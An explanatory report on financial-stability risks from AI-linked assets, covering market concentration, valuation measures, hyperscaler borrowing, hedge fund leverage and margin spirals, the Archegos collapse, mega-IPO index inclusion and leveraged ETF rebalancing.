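# Concentrated AI and Technology Valuations, Financial Stability, and Whether Stress Tests Should Cover AI-Linked Assets

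## What are AI-linked assets, and when does a fall in their price become a threat to the financial system?

AI-linked assets are shares, bonds, loans, fund stakes and derivatives whose value depends mainly on the expected success of artificial intelligence (AI). By late 2026 they had become a large part of what the world's investors own. AI companies make up around half the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, according to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. The S&P 500 makes up around half the value of all listed shares worldwide, so the AI companies in it account for roughly a quarter of the world's stock-market value, not counting the chipmakers listed in Taiwan and South Korea.

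These companies used to build the data centres that train and run AI models mostly out of their own profits, but in 2025 the cost outgrew their cash and they turned to outside finance. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the five technology firms that build most AI data centres: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. In November 2026 the Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of bonds over the year, over twice the 2025 figure and about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies (those that rating agencies think unlikely to default). It put the hyperscalers' combined debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), a Dow Jones report.

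The Bank of England's $4 trillion figure adds up existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). It is not a forecast of losses, and many of these commitments will become ordinary expenses if AI revenue arrives. The total also covers a sixth firm, SpaceX, according to Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, counted only infrastructure debt, guarantees and leases that have yet to start, and estimated that these could exceed $3 trillion, the Hong Kong daily 信報財經新聞 reported in *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*.

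Central banks now warn about both the prices and the debt. Twice a year the Federal Reserve asks a range of market contacts what could damage US financial stability. The share naming AI rose from 30% in autumn 2025 to 50% in spring 2026, according to the May edition of the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026) reported that the November figure was 87%. That figure combines different worries. Some respondents had cyberattacks in mind, while others feared complicated financing or a general fall in share prices. A cyberattack can stop payments without affecting share prices, and a bank can make bad decisions with AI tools regardless of Nvidia's value. Price and credit risk are different because investors lose money when AI companies earn less than they expected, and lenders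 lose money when borrowers cannot pay.

### Who issues AI-linked assets

| Kind of asset | Who issues it | What the holder relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Listed shares | Chipmakers, hyperscalers, power and equipment suppliers on a stock exchange | Profits growing as fast as the share price implies |
| Stakes in private firms | AI developers that have not yet sold shares to the public | A later sale or stock-market listing at a higher price |
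| Corporate bonds | Hyperscalers, chipmakers, data-centre operators | The company staying able to pay interest and principal |
| Data-centre loans | Developers, and separate companies that own one site or project | Tenants paying the rent |
| Securitisations | Companies that pool data-centre loans or leases and sell bonds against them | Rent and loan payments across the pool |
| Funds | Asset managers | The value of whatever the fund holds |
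| Derivatives | Banks, and traders on exchanges | A share price or index, and the other party paying up |

Which assets count as AI-linked is a matter of judgement. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* (October 2025) used a basket of 30 companies that JP Morgan had picked from the S&P 500. It included utilities and property companies as well as technology firms, because data centres need power and land. The July 2026 figure of around half comes from a different basket, which Bank of England staff built from the holdings of AI-focused funds, so the two counts do not match exactly. Commodities are a borderline case. Each megawatt of AI data-centre capacity takes an estimated 20 to 40 tonnes of copper, so AI news can move the copper price, but most copper is used elsewhere and the metal would keep most of its value without AI.

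Private stakes are not priced daily by a market as listed shares are, so a loss can take months to surface. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was valued at $852 billion in March 2026 and counted Nvidia, Amazon and SoftBank among its backers, according to Sky News' *Artificial intelligence could cause global economic downturn, Bank of England governor warns* (2026). Nvidia also makes the chips that run OpenAI's systems. Analysts call it circular financing when a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that then buys the supplier's products. The European Central Bank (ECB) warned in the November edition of its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that such deals make the real demand for AI hard to judge. According to 信報財經新聞, the Federal Reserve noted that a rich supplier might absorb a weak customer's losses and so spare everyone else, but might also be far more exposed to a downturn than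 its balance sheet suggests.

A hyperscaler that wants a data centre without the debt on its own books can use a special purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own an asset and borrow against it. The vehicle borrows to build the data centre, the hyperscaler signs a lease, and the rent repays the lenders. The lenders may be banks or private credit funds, which raise money from investors and lend it directly. How safe the data-centre loan is depends on the terms of the lease and any guarantee behind it. The Bank of England has called these arrangements opaque, and outsiders often cannot tell who would bear the loss if a tenant left.

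### Owning shares and borrowing to own them

Leverage is the use of borrowed money or derivatives to hold more assets than one's own funds would buy. Suppose two investors each hold 100 of AI shares. One paid with her own money, and the other put in 20 of his own and borrowed 80. The shares then lose 40% of their value.

| | Bought outright | Bought with 80 borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Shares before the fall | 100 | 100 |
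| Investor's own money | 100 | 20 |
| Loan | 0 | 80 |
| Shares after the fall | 60 | 60 |
| Investor's loss | 40 | 20 |
| Lender's loss | 0 | 20 |

Suppose two investors each hold AI shares worth 100, one having bought them with her own money and the other having borrowed 80 to buy his, and the price falls by 40%. The first investor loses 40, but her loss leaves no debt unpaid. The second owes 80 and has shares worth 60, so he loses his own 20 and, unless he has money elsewhere, the lender loses another 20. The lender's loss is the loan minus what the shares will sell for, so with this much borrowing it begins once the shares have fallen by more than 20%. If the lender is a bank, the loss reduces its capital, the funds of its own that absorb losses and let it keep lending to households and firms unconnected to AI.

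Lenders rarely wait that long. Suppose the shares have fallen by only 10%. The borrower's shares are now worth 90 against a loan of 80, so his own stake has halved to 10, and his holding has gone from five times his own money to nine times. If the lender insists on five times, he can keep only shares worth 50 and has to sell the other 40, nearly half of what he has left, in a falling market. His sales push the price down further, which forces some other borrowers in the same position to sell as well.

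Losses on assets owned outright can still hurt the economy. People who feel poorer spend less, and companies with falling share prices tend to invest less, so a crash can cause a recession without causing a bank to fail. But the owners absorb the losses themselves instead of passing them on through a chain of debts.

Leverage is also hard to see from outside. Archegos Capital Management, a private investment firm, used total return swaps, in which a bank pays the client any gain on a share and collects any loss without the client buying the share. Archegos collapsed in March 2021 when it could not meet its banks' demands for more collateral on swaps tied to several technology companies. Bank of England staff cite the case as proof that a problem that seems confined to share prices can reach large banks through their prime brokerage units, which lend money and securities to hedge funds.

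### Triggers, vulnerabilities and amplification

The Federal Reserve distinguishes shocks, which nobody can reliably predict, from vulnerabilities, which build up slowly enough for supervisors to monitor. The distinction separates the claim that AI shares might fall from the claim that the financial system would cope badly if they did, two claims that people often confuse.

A trigger is news that changes expectations. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek announced a reasoning model that cast doubt on how much computing power AI would need, and the shares of many companies that supply AI developers fell as a result. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports other possible triggers named by Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey: markets may have overvalued the returns, the profits may arrive late, or the public may lose trust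 in the technology. A trigger can also be unrelated to AI. In April 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned that war in the Middle East could tighten funding markets and strain AI borrowers, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*. AI can also trigger trouble in other industries, as in early 2026, when new models led investors to doubt the prospects of software companies.

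A vulnerability is a weakness that exists before a shock. Leverage is the clearest example. By the Federal Reserve's measure, hedge fund leverage is at its highest since the data began in 2013.

A mismatch between long-lived assets and short-term funding can also make a fall in prices a threat to the financial system. A fund that lends for years but lets its investors withdraw at short notice is safe only while few of them do. In spring 2026 some US business development companies, funds that lend mainly to smaller firms, limited withdrawals after investors grew worried about the loans. A fund that cannot limit withdrawals may have to sell quickly at low prices, which reduces the value of the same assets held by others. AI finance also has the opposite mismatch, in which debt can outlast the usefulness of the asset it funds. Lenders have provided debt lasting more than ten years, most of it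 for data-centre buildings, and the Bank of England points out that a building may stop being useful sooner if it cannot house the latest chips. That would not start a run, but it could leave a borrower owing money on a building that no longer earns income.

Shared exposure is harder to measure. A pension fund may hold Nvidia shares through an index fund, a hyperscaler's bonds directly and a data-centre loan through a private credit fund. These holdings look well diversified, but the same piece of news could reduce the value of all three. The ECB judges that euro area banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI-linked assets, but it worries about their links with non-bank financial firms, such as hedge funds, private credit funds, insurers and pension funds. A bank that lends to a hedge fund holding chip shares is exposed to AI even if the bank owns no AI-linked assets itself.

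Amplification happens when the trigger meets the vulnerability and the first loss causes further losses, as when the borrower in the example had to sell 40 of shares after a fall of 10%. It has already happened on a modest scale. In November 2026, according to Morningstar, the Bank of England said that hedge funds cutting their borrowing had amplified the recent falls in share prices, with little effect on other markets. The Bank added that in a worse shock the same funds might sell government bonds to cover their losses on shares.

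### When a loss becomes systemic

Systemic risk is the risk that the financial system fails to provide vital services, such as payments, credit and insurance, with serious harm to the economy. Investors can lose trillions without any of those services stopping, so the danger depends less on how far prices fall than on who holds the assets and how they paid for them.

Official concern about AI-linked assets has grown in little more than a year. In October 2025 Bank of England staff wrote that a fall in their prices would not necessarily have severe consequences for financial stability, because the AI boom had so far mainly involved shares. In July 2026 the Bank still thought that a fall in share prices alone was unlikely to threaten UK stability directly, but it described the risks from AI debt as building rapidly. By November it warned that the growth of AI financing had made stress in one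 market more likely to spread to others. The concern has shifted from share prices to AI-related borrowing, although the two are connected because a company usually finds it harder to borrow when its share price falls.

This kind of risk is handled by macroprudential policy, which is regulation and monitoring aimed at the stability of the whole financial system instead of single firms. An ordinary bank supervisor checks whether one bank could survive a loss. A macroprudential authority also considers what happens if every bank and fund protects itself in the same way at once, because a sale that is prudent for one firm can be ruinous when all of them attempt it. One of its tools is the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks hold in normal times so that they can absorb losses and keep lending in bad times. The UK rate is 2%.

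Several bodies monitor risks to the financial system. In the UK, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has a legal duty to identify systemic risks and act against them. The ECB monitors the euro area, and the European Systemic Risk Board covers the whole European Union. In the US, the Federal Reserve works alongside the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of the main financial regulators. Internationally, the Financial Stability Board coordinates national authorities, and the IMF publishes an assessment of global financial stability twice a year. In October 2025, the IMF warned that concentration in some markets had reached historic highs and that prices can fall abruptly after a technology boom.

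These authorities supervise banks closely, non-banks much less closely, and hyperscalers' borrowing hardly at all. They therefore need to work out how far the damage would spread if AI-linked assets fell sharply, including whether it would reach the lenders on whom the rest of the economy depends, and decide whether to test for that event explicitly. Their main tool is the stress test, which calculates losses and remaining capital or cash under a severe hypothetical scenario. They already test for general recessions and market crashes, but it is debatable whether those scenarios would capture the losses from a crash that began with AI.

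## How concentrated and how highly valued are these companies?

The thirty companies in the JP Morgan basket that Bank of England staff used made up about 26% of the value of the S&P 500 in late 2022 and about 44% in October 2025. Their value relative to the rest of the index grew about 2.2-fold in those three years. The Bank's newer, fund-based basket rose from about a quarter of the index in 2022 to about half on 25 June 2026.

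A fall in AI shares lowers an index more when they make up more of its value. If AI shares lose 40% and all other shares hold their price, an index with a quarter of its value in AI falls by 10%, and one with half its value in AI falls by 20%.

Both baskets somewhat exaggerate the speed of the climb because they trace companies that investors now associate with AI back to 2022, and companies chosen for their success today will have grown since then. This does not affect today's level, but that level is imprecise because a basket counts each company in full or not at all. Alphabet, for example, counts at its whole market value although it still earns most of its revenue from advertising.

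Some measures of concentration don't depend on deciding which companies count as AI companies. RBC Wealth Management's *The ‘Great Narrowing’* adds up the ten largest companies, whatever they do. Benzinga's *These 20 Stocks Now Make Up Half Of The S&P 500* (2025) does the same for the twenty largest, using figures from SIFMA, a trade body for the securities industry. Benzinga's *Tech's Grip On S&P 500 Hits Record 39%* (2026) uses the official information technology sector instead.

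| What the measure counts | Share of the S&P 500 | Earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| JP Morgan's 30 AI-affected companies | about 44%, October 2025 | about 26%, late 2022 |
| Companies held by AI-focused funds | about half, June 2026 | about a quarter, 2022 |
| Ten largest companies | 40.7%, end of 2025 | 18–23%, 1990 to 2015 |
| Twenty largest companies | 50.8%, October 2025 | 45.9%, a year before |
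| Information technology sector | 39%, June 2026 | about 33%, dot-com peak |

The sector figure is lower than the AI figures because the index classifies Alphabet and Meta as communication companies, and Amazon and Tesla as consumer companies. The AI baskets include such companies regardless of sector. So "half the index" is a fair summary of how much value investors connect with AI, but too high an estimate of how much would disappear without it.

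Heavy market concentration is older than the technology industry. According to Morningstar's *Stock market concentration has surpassed its 1930s peak*, the ten largest US companies regularly made up more than a quarter of the market between the 1920s and the late 1960s. The market then broadened for decades. But those earlier companies sold telephones, cars and oil, and one piece of news rarely hurt them all. In 2025 the market was more concentrated than in the dot-com bubble, the surge in internet shares that collapsed in 2000, according to *What's behind the resilience of US equity prices* (Grothe, Manu and Tomov, 2025), written for the ECB.

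The Bank of England also applied its newer basket to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the UK. AI companies have the most weight in markets where the big suppliers are listed. The chipmaker TSMC dominates Taiwan's main index, and Samsung and SK Hynix dominate South Korea's. Japan's large-company index includes makers of chip equipment and the technology investor SoftBank, but also carmakers and banks. The UK's FTSE 100, full of banks, miners, oil companies and drugmakers, has considerably less direct exposure than the US or East Asian indices. British investors are still exposed indirectly, because the Bank expects a fall in AI shares to pull down share prices worldwide.

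### What investors pay for a dollar of profit

The forward price-earnings ratio divides a share's price by analysts' forecast of profit per share over the next twelve months. In early October 2025, the median AI share in the JP Morgan basket traded at 31 times expected profit, against 19 for the wider S&P 500, according to Bank of England staff. At those prices, $100 bought $3.23 of expected annual profit from the median AI company and $5.26 from the wider index.

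Forward ratios depend on earnings forecasts, which can be wrong. The CAPE ratio, which the economist Robert Shiller developed, avoids forecasts by dividing the price by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years. In August 2026 the S&P 500's CAPE ratio was close to its historical peak, according to *The AI boom*, a post on the ECB's blog by Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026).

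CAPE has its own bias. It makes fast-growing companies look more expensive because it compares their share price with their average profit over the past ten years, which is well below their current profit. For example, suppose two companies' shares both cost 25 times last year's profit. If profits grew over the decade by 3% a year after inflation at the first company and 20% a year at the second, the first has a CAPE of about 28 and the second about 50.

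A third measure, the excess CAPE yield, compares shares with government bonds:

excess CAPE yield = 1/CAPE − real bond yield

The real bond yield is the return on a long-term government bond after inflation. Suppose an index stands at 6,000 and its companies earned an average of 150 a year over the past decade in today's money. The CAPE ratio is 6,000/150 = 40, and its inverse is 1/40, or 2.5%. Subtracting a real bond yield of 2% gives an excess CAPE yield of 0.5 percentage points, which is a small reward for the extra risk of owning shares.

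The excess yield also depends on interest rates. If the real bond yield in the example rises to 2.5%, the excess yield falls to zero. To restore it to 0.5 points, the CAPE would have to fall to about 33 and the index to 5,000, a 17% drop without any bad news about profits or AI. This is a realistic way for prices to fall, since major central banks have been tightening policy, according to the ECB's November 2026 review.

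In July 2026 the Bank of England found that the S&P 500's excess CAPE yield was still edging down towards levels last seen during the dot-com bubble. When Bank staff excluded the thirty AI companies in JP Morgan's basket, the yield on the remaining shares was still around its lowest since 2007. A similar measure that uses profit forecasts three years ahead, rather than the past profits used in CAPE, was also unusually low.

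AI enthusiasm therefore cannot fully explain high share prices. This makes the market more fragile, because investors who sell their AI shares will not find other shares cheap.

The AI giants are nevertheless more expensive than the rest. RBC Wealth Management's *The Narrowing Of Focus* compares the ordinary S&P 500, which weights companies by market value, with a version that weights them equally. The ordinary index trades at a premium of nearly 30% to the equal-weighted one, up from about 13% just before the pandemic. British shares have also looked expensive, despite having little exposure to AI. In December 2025 their valuations were close to the most stretched since 2008, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*.

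AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, but the Bank of England still described their valuations as high in its November report, according to CFi.CN's *英国央行警示AI借贷激增加剧全球金融风险* (2026).

### Are the prices justified?

A high ratio of price to profit implies that investors expect profits to grow quickly. AI companies trade at 31 times profit and ordinary companies at 19. If the AI companies' ratio falls to 19 in five years, their profits must by then have risen by a factor of 1.63 (31/19) relative to ordinary companies' profits for their shareholders to do as well as owners of the wider index. That takes roughly 10% a year of extra growth, so if ordinary companies' profits grow by 7% a year, AI companies' profits must grow by about 18%. If the ratio takes ten years to fall, they must grow by about 12% a year. The calculation ignores dividends, which ordinary companies tend to pay more generously,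 so the required growth is a little higher.

Growth of 18% a year is demanding but not absurd, since Nvidia and Alphabet both grew faster than that in the first half of the 2020s. According to Bank of England staff, a 2025 analysis by Albori and co-authors at the Bank of Italy similarly found that the valuations are justifiable if the forecast earnings growth materialises. This finding is not evidence that the forecasts will prove accurate.

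If a company misses its growth forecast, its share price can fall even while its profits grow. Suppose profits grow by 18% a year for two years, and analysts then forecast only ordinary growth, so that the price-to-earnings ratio drops from 31 to 19. Profits would be 39% higher than at the start, but the share price would be 15% lower.

Some evidence supports the high valuations. Grothe and colleagues link the strength of US shares since 2023 to expected profit growth from AI as well as to investors' appetite for risk. According to Oninvest's *Fear of lost profits led to inflated valuations of bigtechs, ECB confident*, ECB officials have contrasted today's AI companies, which are highly profitable and sell much besides AI, with the loss-making start-ups of the dot-com years. The officials also cited the companies' low debt, though that point has weakened as hyperscalers borrow more. Good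 earnings news supported the rise in share prices in the first half of 2026, according to the Bank of England.

Slok (2026), in *AI and Financial Stability*, argues that demand for AI computing is unlikely to hit the kind of ceiling that ended earlier building booms, because AI has uses in every industry. Slok works for Apollo Global Management, a large private lender that stands to gain from demand for AI finance. He compares the boom to the building of the railways. Demand for rail travel did grow for decades, but many people who bought railway shares during the booms still lost money.

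The forecasts could prove too optimistic even if AI does not fail, because they depend on several things going right together, which the Bank of England groups under capacity, adoption and finance. Suppliers must deliver enough chips, electricity and water, and a few specialised companies concentrated in East Asia make many of the crucial parts. AI must become reliable and cheap enough for businesses to use at scale, and they must adopt it quickly. Complex tasks can require so much computing that their cost may rule out widespread use. Investors and lenders must also keep supplying money until the revenue arrives.

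If each condition had an independent 80% chance of holding, all three would hold only about half the time. In reality they are linked, because strong adoption makes finance easier to raise and finance pays for capacity. These links increase the chance that all three hold, but they also mean that one failure can cause the others.

Part of today's profit also comes from the building boom. If a hyperscaler buys chips for 100 and the chipmaker earns a profit of 50 on the sale, the chipmaker books the full profit this year, while the hyperscaler spreads the cost over perhaps five years, at 20 a year. Their combined profit rises by 30 this year before any customer has paid for AI. If the hyperscaler stops buying, the chipmaker's profit disappears at once, but the hyperscaler's costs continue. A forward price-earnings ratio calculated during the boom therefore makes the group look cheaper than it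 would if spending were steady.

Andersson and colleagues think that a correction is likely whether or not today's prices are rational. They give two explanations. In the first, overconfident investors bid prices too high and later lose their confidence. The second, drawn from a 2009 paper by the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, involves perfectly rational investors.

A standard formula values a share at next year's dividend divided by the return investors require minus the growth rate. With a dividend of 1, a required return of 8% and certain growth of 4%, the share is worth 1/0.04 = 25. If growth is instead equally likely to be 2% or 6%, the share is worth 16.7 in the bad case and 50 in the good one, an average of 33.3. Expected growth is still 4%, but uncertainty raises the price by a third, because the good case adds 25 to the value while the bad case subtracts only 8.3.

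Investors can spread this risk across other holdings while a new technology is small, but not once the whole economy depends on it. They then demand a higher return, say 10%. If the technology succeeds and growth turns out to be 6%, the share is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.06) = 25, a quarter less than before the success. Andersson and colleagues acknowledge that very strong profit growth could outweigh this effect.

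The forecast of a correction relies on a few famous booms, in railways, electricity, radio and the internet, and people remember booms that burst more readily than technologies whose shares rose steadily. It also has no date. Prices could go much higher first, and might stay above today's level after the correction. The forecast is still useful to supervisors, who can prepare for a large fall without first settling whether AI shares are in a bubble.

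### Index funds and very large listings

An index fund buys every company in an index in proportion to its market value. Of each $100 a saver puts into an S&P 500 fund, about $40 goes to ten companies. When those companies' shares rise faster than the rest, their weight in the fund rises without the fund buying anything. The ECB (2026) calculates that about 70% of the increase in euro area holdings of US shares between 2015 and 2025 came from such changes in value, and the rest from net purchases. Andersson and colleagues estimate that euro area households hold around €440 billion of US technology shares through funds, often without realising how concentrated those funds are.

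Index funds own an average of 24% of companies' freely tradable shares, according to a Bloomberg estimate in IR Impact's *SpaceX IPO shines light on the market structures that shape valuation* (2026). These funds buy when savers add money and sell when savers withdraw it, regardless of whether a share is expensive. Slok expects this to strengthen price trends in both directions but does not estimate by how much.

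Index funds also have to buy a company's shares when it enters their index. SpaceX, a rocket and satellite company that also develops AI, sold shares to the public in June 2026 in the largest initial public offering (IPO) in history. CME Group's *The SpaceX Mega IPO* put the company's expected value at $1.75 trillion to $2 trillion. SpaceX lost $4.94 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion, according to Randewich's Reuters article *MSCI confirms early index inclusion rules ahead of SpaceX IPO*. The expected value was 94 to 107 times its 2025 revenue, and the company had no price-earnings ratio because it had no earnings.

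Even so, SpaceX starts with a small weight in most indices. Providers usually weight a company by its free float, which excludes the shares held by founders and other long-term holders. MSCI's *What the SpaceX IPO Means for Investors* (2026) simulated a free float of 25% and found that SpaceX would make up only 0.58% of MSCI's main US index. MSCI's *How Megacap IPOs in 2026 Could Reshape Global Benchmarks* looks at ten very large private companies and finds that only four would qualify for a global index with a free float of 5%. With a free float of 95%, all ten would qualify, and three would rank among the index's 30 largest members.

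Index providers have changed their rules to admit such companies sooner:

- Since 1 May 2026 the Nasdaq 100 has admitted a newcomer after 15 trading days if it ranks among the 40 largest members, according to Financial Investigator's *Ethenea* (2026). Nasdaq also dropped its requirement that at least 10% of the shares trade freely.
- MSCI planned to add SpaceX ten trading days after its first day of trading, according to Randewich.
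- FTSE Russell, another large index provider, adopted a fast-entry rule as well.
- S&P has been more cautious. In May 2026 it was considering cutting its twelve-month wait to six months and dropping its profitability test for the largest companies, according to Financial Investigator. But FN2's *The Mega-IPO Era Is Rewiring Equity Market Structure*, a vendor's comparison of the rules that providers chose, lists the twelve-month wait and the profitability test as the S&P 500's rule.

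If S&P keeps both conditions, SpaceX cannot enter the S&P 500 before mid-2027, and then only if it is profitable. Its listing raised AI's weight in the Nasdaq 100 and global indices well before it could do so in the S&P 500, the index used in most discussions of concentration.

Nasdaq's treatment of companies with few tradable shares could strain the market most. The new rules count a free float of 4% as if it were 12%, according to Rankia Pro's *Mega IPO 2026*. At that float, a company worth $2 trillion would have $80 billion of tradable shares but an index weight based on $240 billion. If index funds held 5% of each member's index value, they would need $12 billion of the shares, or 15% of those available to trade. Morningstar's *The SpaceX IPO* (2026) points out that Nasdaq's wait of 15 trading days lets the first price swings pass and makes the purchase cheaper for funds, but the wait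 does not make more shares available. A special feature in the ECB's November 2026 review, *Financial stability risks from large IPOs, equity issuance and passive investing* (Scommegna, 2026), covers these risks.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, may also go public. In June 2026, MSCI described both companies as on the verge of historically large listings, and in July the Bank of England still expected them to list. The listings would raise concentration far less than rising share prices have since 2022. If AI companies made up half of a $60 trillion index, adding three newcomers worth $3 trillion in total would raise the AI share to about 52% if all the newcomers' shares were freely tradable, and to less than 51% if only a quarter were.

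The new shares also need buyers at a time when existing companies are selling more of their own. Alphabet alone raised just under $85 billion in the second quarter of 2026. More shares reach the market after lock-ups, the periods following a listing when insiders may not sell. Barclays, an investment bank, says share buybacks may offset less of this supply than in the past, though it considers the market deep enough to absorb it.

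Selling shares has an advantage over borrowing for financial stability. The Bank of England argues that money from shareholders can leave AI companies with more room to borrow later and make lenders more confident.

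## How could a fall in share prices be amplified and spread to other markets?

Most owners of AI shares bought them with their own money and could hold them through a crash. A fall in prices grows when other holders have to sell because of their debts or their own rules, whatever they think the shares are worth. Two such groups, hedge funds that borrow from prime brokers and leveraged exchange-traded funds (ETFs), have grown quickly. Leveraged ETFs use borrowing or derivatives to multiply the daily return of an index or share.

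### Margin calls

When a hedge fund buys shares with a loan from its prime broker, the broker keeps the shares as collateral and requires the fund's own money in the position, called margin, to be at least an agreed fraction of the position's value. Suppose the broker requires margin of one third, and a fund uses $100 million of its own money and a $200 million loan to buy $300 million of chip shares, giving it leverage of 3. The shares then fall by 10%.

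| $ million | Before the fall | After a 10% fall | After the forced sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 300 | 270 | 210 |
| Loan | 200 | 200 | 140 |
| Fund's own money | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Leverage | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

The broker now requires $90 million, a third of the position's $270 million value, but the fund has only $70 million of its own money. The broker therefore demands another $20 million, which traders call a margin call. A fund with spare cash can pay without selling shares. A fund without it has to sell $60 million of shares, three times the shortfall, because selling doesn't add to its own money. The sale only reduces the position to $210 million, a third of which is the $70 million the fund has.

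For a fund at its limit, the general rule is:

forced sale as a share of the original holding = (leverage − 1) × percentage fall

If share prices fall 10%, a fund that keeps its leverage at 2 has to sell shares worth 10% of what it held before the fall. At leverage of 3 it has to sell 20%, and at 5 it has to sell 40%.

The broker may also tighten its terms after a sharp fall, because brokers set margin partly by how much a share's price has been moving. If the broker in the example raises its requirement from a third to 40%, the fund's $70 million supports only $175 million of shares, and the fund has to sell $95 million. The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen, who modelled these dynamics in 2009, called selling caused by losses a loss spiral and selling caused by tighter terms a margin spiral.

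How far prices fall in the spiral depends on how much the sales move the price. Suppose leveraged funds together own 5% of all chip shares at leverage of 3, and selling 1% of all chip shares lowers their price by 2%. After a 10% fall, the funds sell about a fifth of their holdings to return to that leverage. This is 1% of all the shares, so the price drops by another 2%. Each round is a fifth as large as the one before, and the total fall settles at about 12.5%. If the funds own 10% of the shares at leverage of 4, each round is 60% as large as the last and the total fall approaches 25%. If they owned 17% at leverage of 4, the rounds would not shrink, and prices would keep falling until the funds had nothing left to sell or other buyers found the shares cheap.

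These inputs are guesses, because supervisors do not publish the share of AI companies that leveraged funds own, and nobody knows how far a given sale would move prices in a panic.

Several things slow a margin spiral. Many funds borrow less than their brokers allow. If a fund may hold shares worth three times its equity but holds only twice its equity, it gets no margin call until those shares have fallen by 25%. Large funds often negotiate terms that stop a broker from raising margins for weeks or months. Many also hold short positions, in which they sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply, and these gain when the market falls.

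### How much hedge funds have borrowed

In July 2026 the Bank of England reported that hedge funds' equity prime brokerage balances, a measure of the share trading they finance through banks, had grown by around 40% worldwide in a year to a record. It also reported that hedge funds had concentrated their share positions in particular sectors, such as semiconductors. The figure on balances came from supervisors, but the finding on concentration came from the Bank's conversations with market participants, which are weaker evidence.

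The Bank of England's *Opening remarks* (2026), from the press conference for that report, treat the record balances as a sign of rising leverage. That is a fair inference, but the 40% rise in balances does not mean that leverage rose by 40%. Balances measure how much finance the funds use, while leverage compares that amount with the funds' own money. A fund that keeps its leverage at 3 has to borrow more as its shares rise, just as it has to sell when they fall. The main index of US chip shares rose by 97% in the first half of 2026, so part of the increase in balances reflects higher share prices. Even so, the funds now hold a larger position that could fall in value.

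Federal Reserve data also show record hedge fund leverage, but they cover much more than AI. A small number of funds account for the record, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese news report on the Federal Reserve's November review. The borrowing supports trades in US government bonds and interest-rate derivatives as well as shares. The Bank of England likewise described hedge fund leverage in November as high by historical standards. Neither central bank has published a figure for borrowing against AI shares alone.

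The concentration among a few funds gives supervisors fewer firms to watch, and most hedge funds could fail without much effect on anyone else. But the largest funds often borrow from the same banks, and each bank sees only its own loans.

### Archegos

The collapse of Archegos Capital Management in March 2021 is a well-documented case of hidden leverage in shares causing large losses at banks. Archegos, which managed the fortune of one investor, Bill Hwang, made most of its bets through total return swaps with several banks. The banks bought the shares to cover the swaps, so public filings listed the banks as owners and did not mention Archegos. Each bank knew its own dealings with Archegos but had only a rough idea of its dealings with the others.

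According to US prosecutors, Archegos's positions grew from about $10 billion to more than $160 billion in roughly a year, while its own money rose from $1.5 billion to more than $35 billion. Its leverage at the end of that period, between 4 and 5, was high for a share portfolio but not extreme. But Archegos had bought so much of a few companies that its purchases had pushed up their share prices, and few other investors wanted the shares at those prices.

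On 22 March the media company ViacomCBS, one of Archegos's largest holdings, announced a sale of new shares. Its share price roughly halved in four trading days. By 25 March Archegos had $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money left against positions of about $120 billion, according to the investigation that Credit Suisse commissioned from the law firm Paul, Weiss. Its leverage had jumped to about 12 or 13 because losses had shrunk its own money much faster than its positions.

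Archegos could not meet its margin calls. Its banks discussed selling the shares slowly together, but they did not agree, and each had a reason to sell before the others. The banks that sold first lost little or nothing. Credit Suisse, which sold more slowly, lost about $5.5 billion, and Nomura lost about $2.9 billion. Together, the banks lost more than $10 billion.

Credit Suisse was especially exposed because it had asked for so little collateral. In the worked example, the broker lends $200 million against $300 million of shares, so it loses nothing unless the shares fall by more than a third. Credit Suisse's collateral on the Archegos swaps averaged about 7.5% of their starting value, and the bank did not raise it as the shares went up. Collateral of $7.50 on a $100 share covers only 3.75% of the position once the share reaches $200.

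The damage stayed with the banks, and the S&P 500 rose that week. Archegos therefore shows that a share portfolio can cost a bank billions, but it is weak evidence that such a failure drags down the whole market. Shares in Nvidia and the hyperscalers also trade in such large volumes that no single fund could dominate them as Archegos dominated its holdings. The comparable danger today is that many funds hold the same chip shares, while each broker judges its client's position as if nobody else had to sell.

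### The daily trade of leveraged ETFs

A leveraged ETF does every evening what a hedge fund at its borrowing limit does after a margin call. Call the fund's assets A, its multiple L and the day's return on its index r. In the morning the fund holds an exposure of L × A to the index. By the close, that exposure has changed to LA(1 + r), and the fund's assets have changed to A(1 + Lr). To deliver L times the next day's return, the fund needs an exposure of L times its new assets, so it has to trade the difference:

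LA(1 + Lr) − LA(1 + r) = L(L − 1) × r × A

A fund with $100 million in assets that doubles the daily return starts with $200 million of exposure. After a 5% fall, it has $190 million of exposure and $90 million in assets. It now needs only $180 million of exposure, so it sells $10 million. The formula gives the same amount, 2 × 1 × 5% × $100 million = $10 million.

The formula works for other kinds of fund too, as long as they keep a fixed proportion of their assets in shares.

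| Fund | L | L(L − 1) | Trade per $100 of assets after a 5% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% shares, 40% bonds | 0.6 | −0.24 | buys $1.20 |
| Ordinary index fund | 1 | 0 | none |
| Double daily return | 2 | 2 | sells $10 |
| Triple daily return | 3 | 6 | sells $30 |
| Inverse (gains when the index falls) | −1 | 2 | sells $10 |
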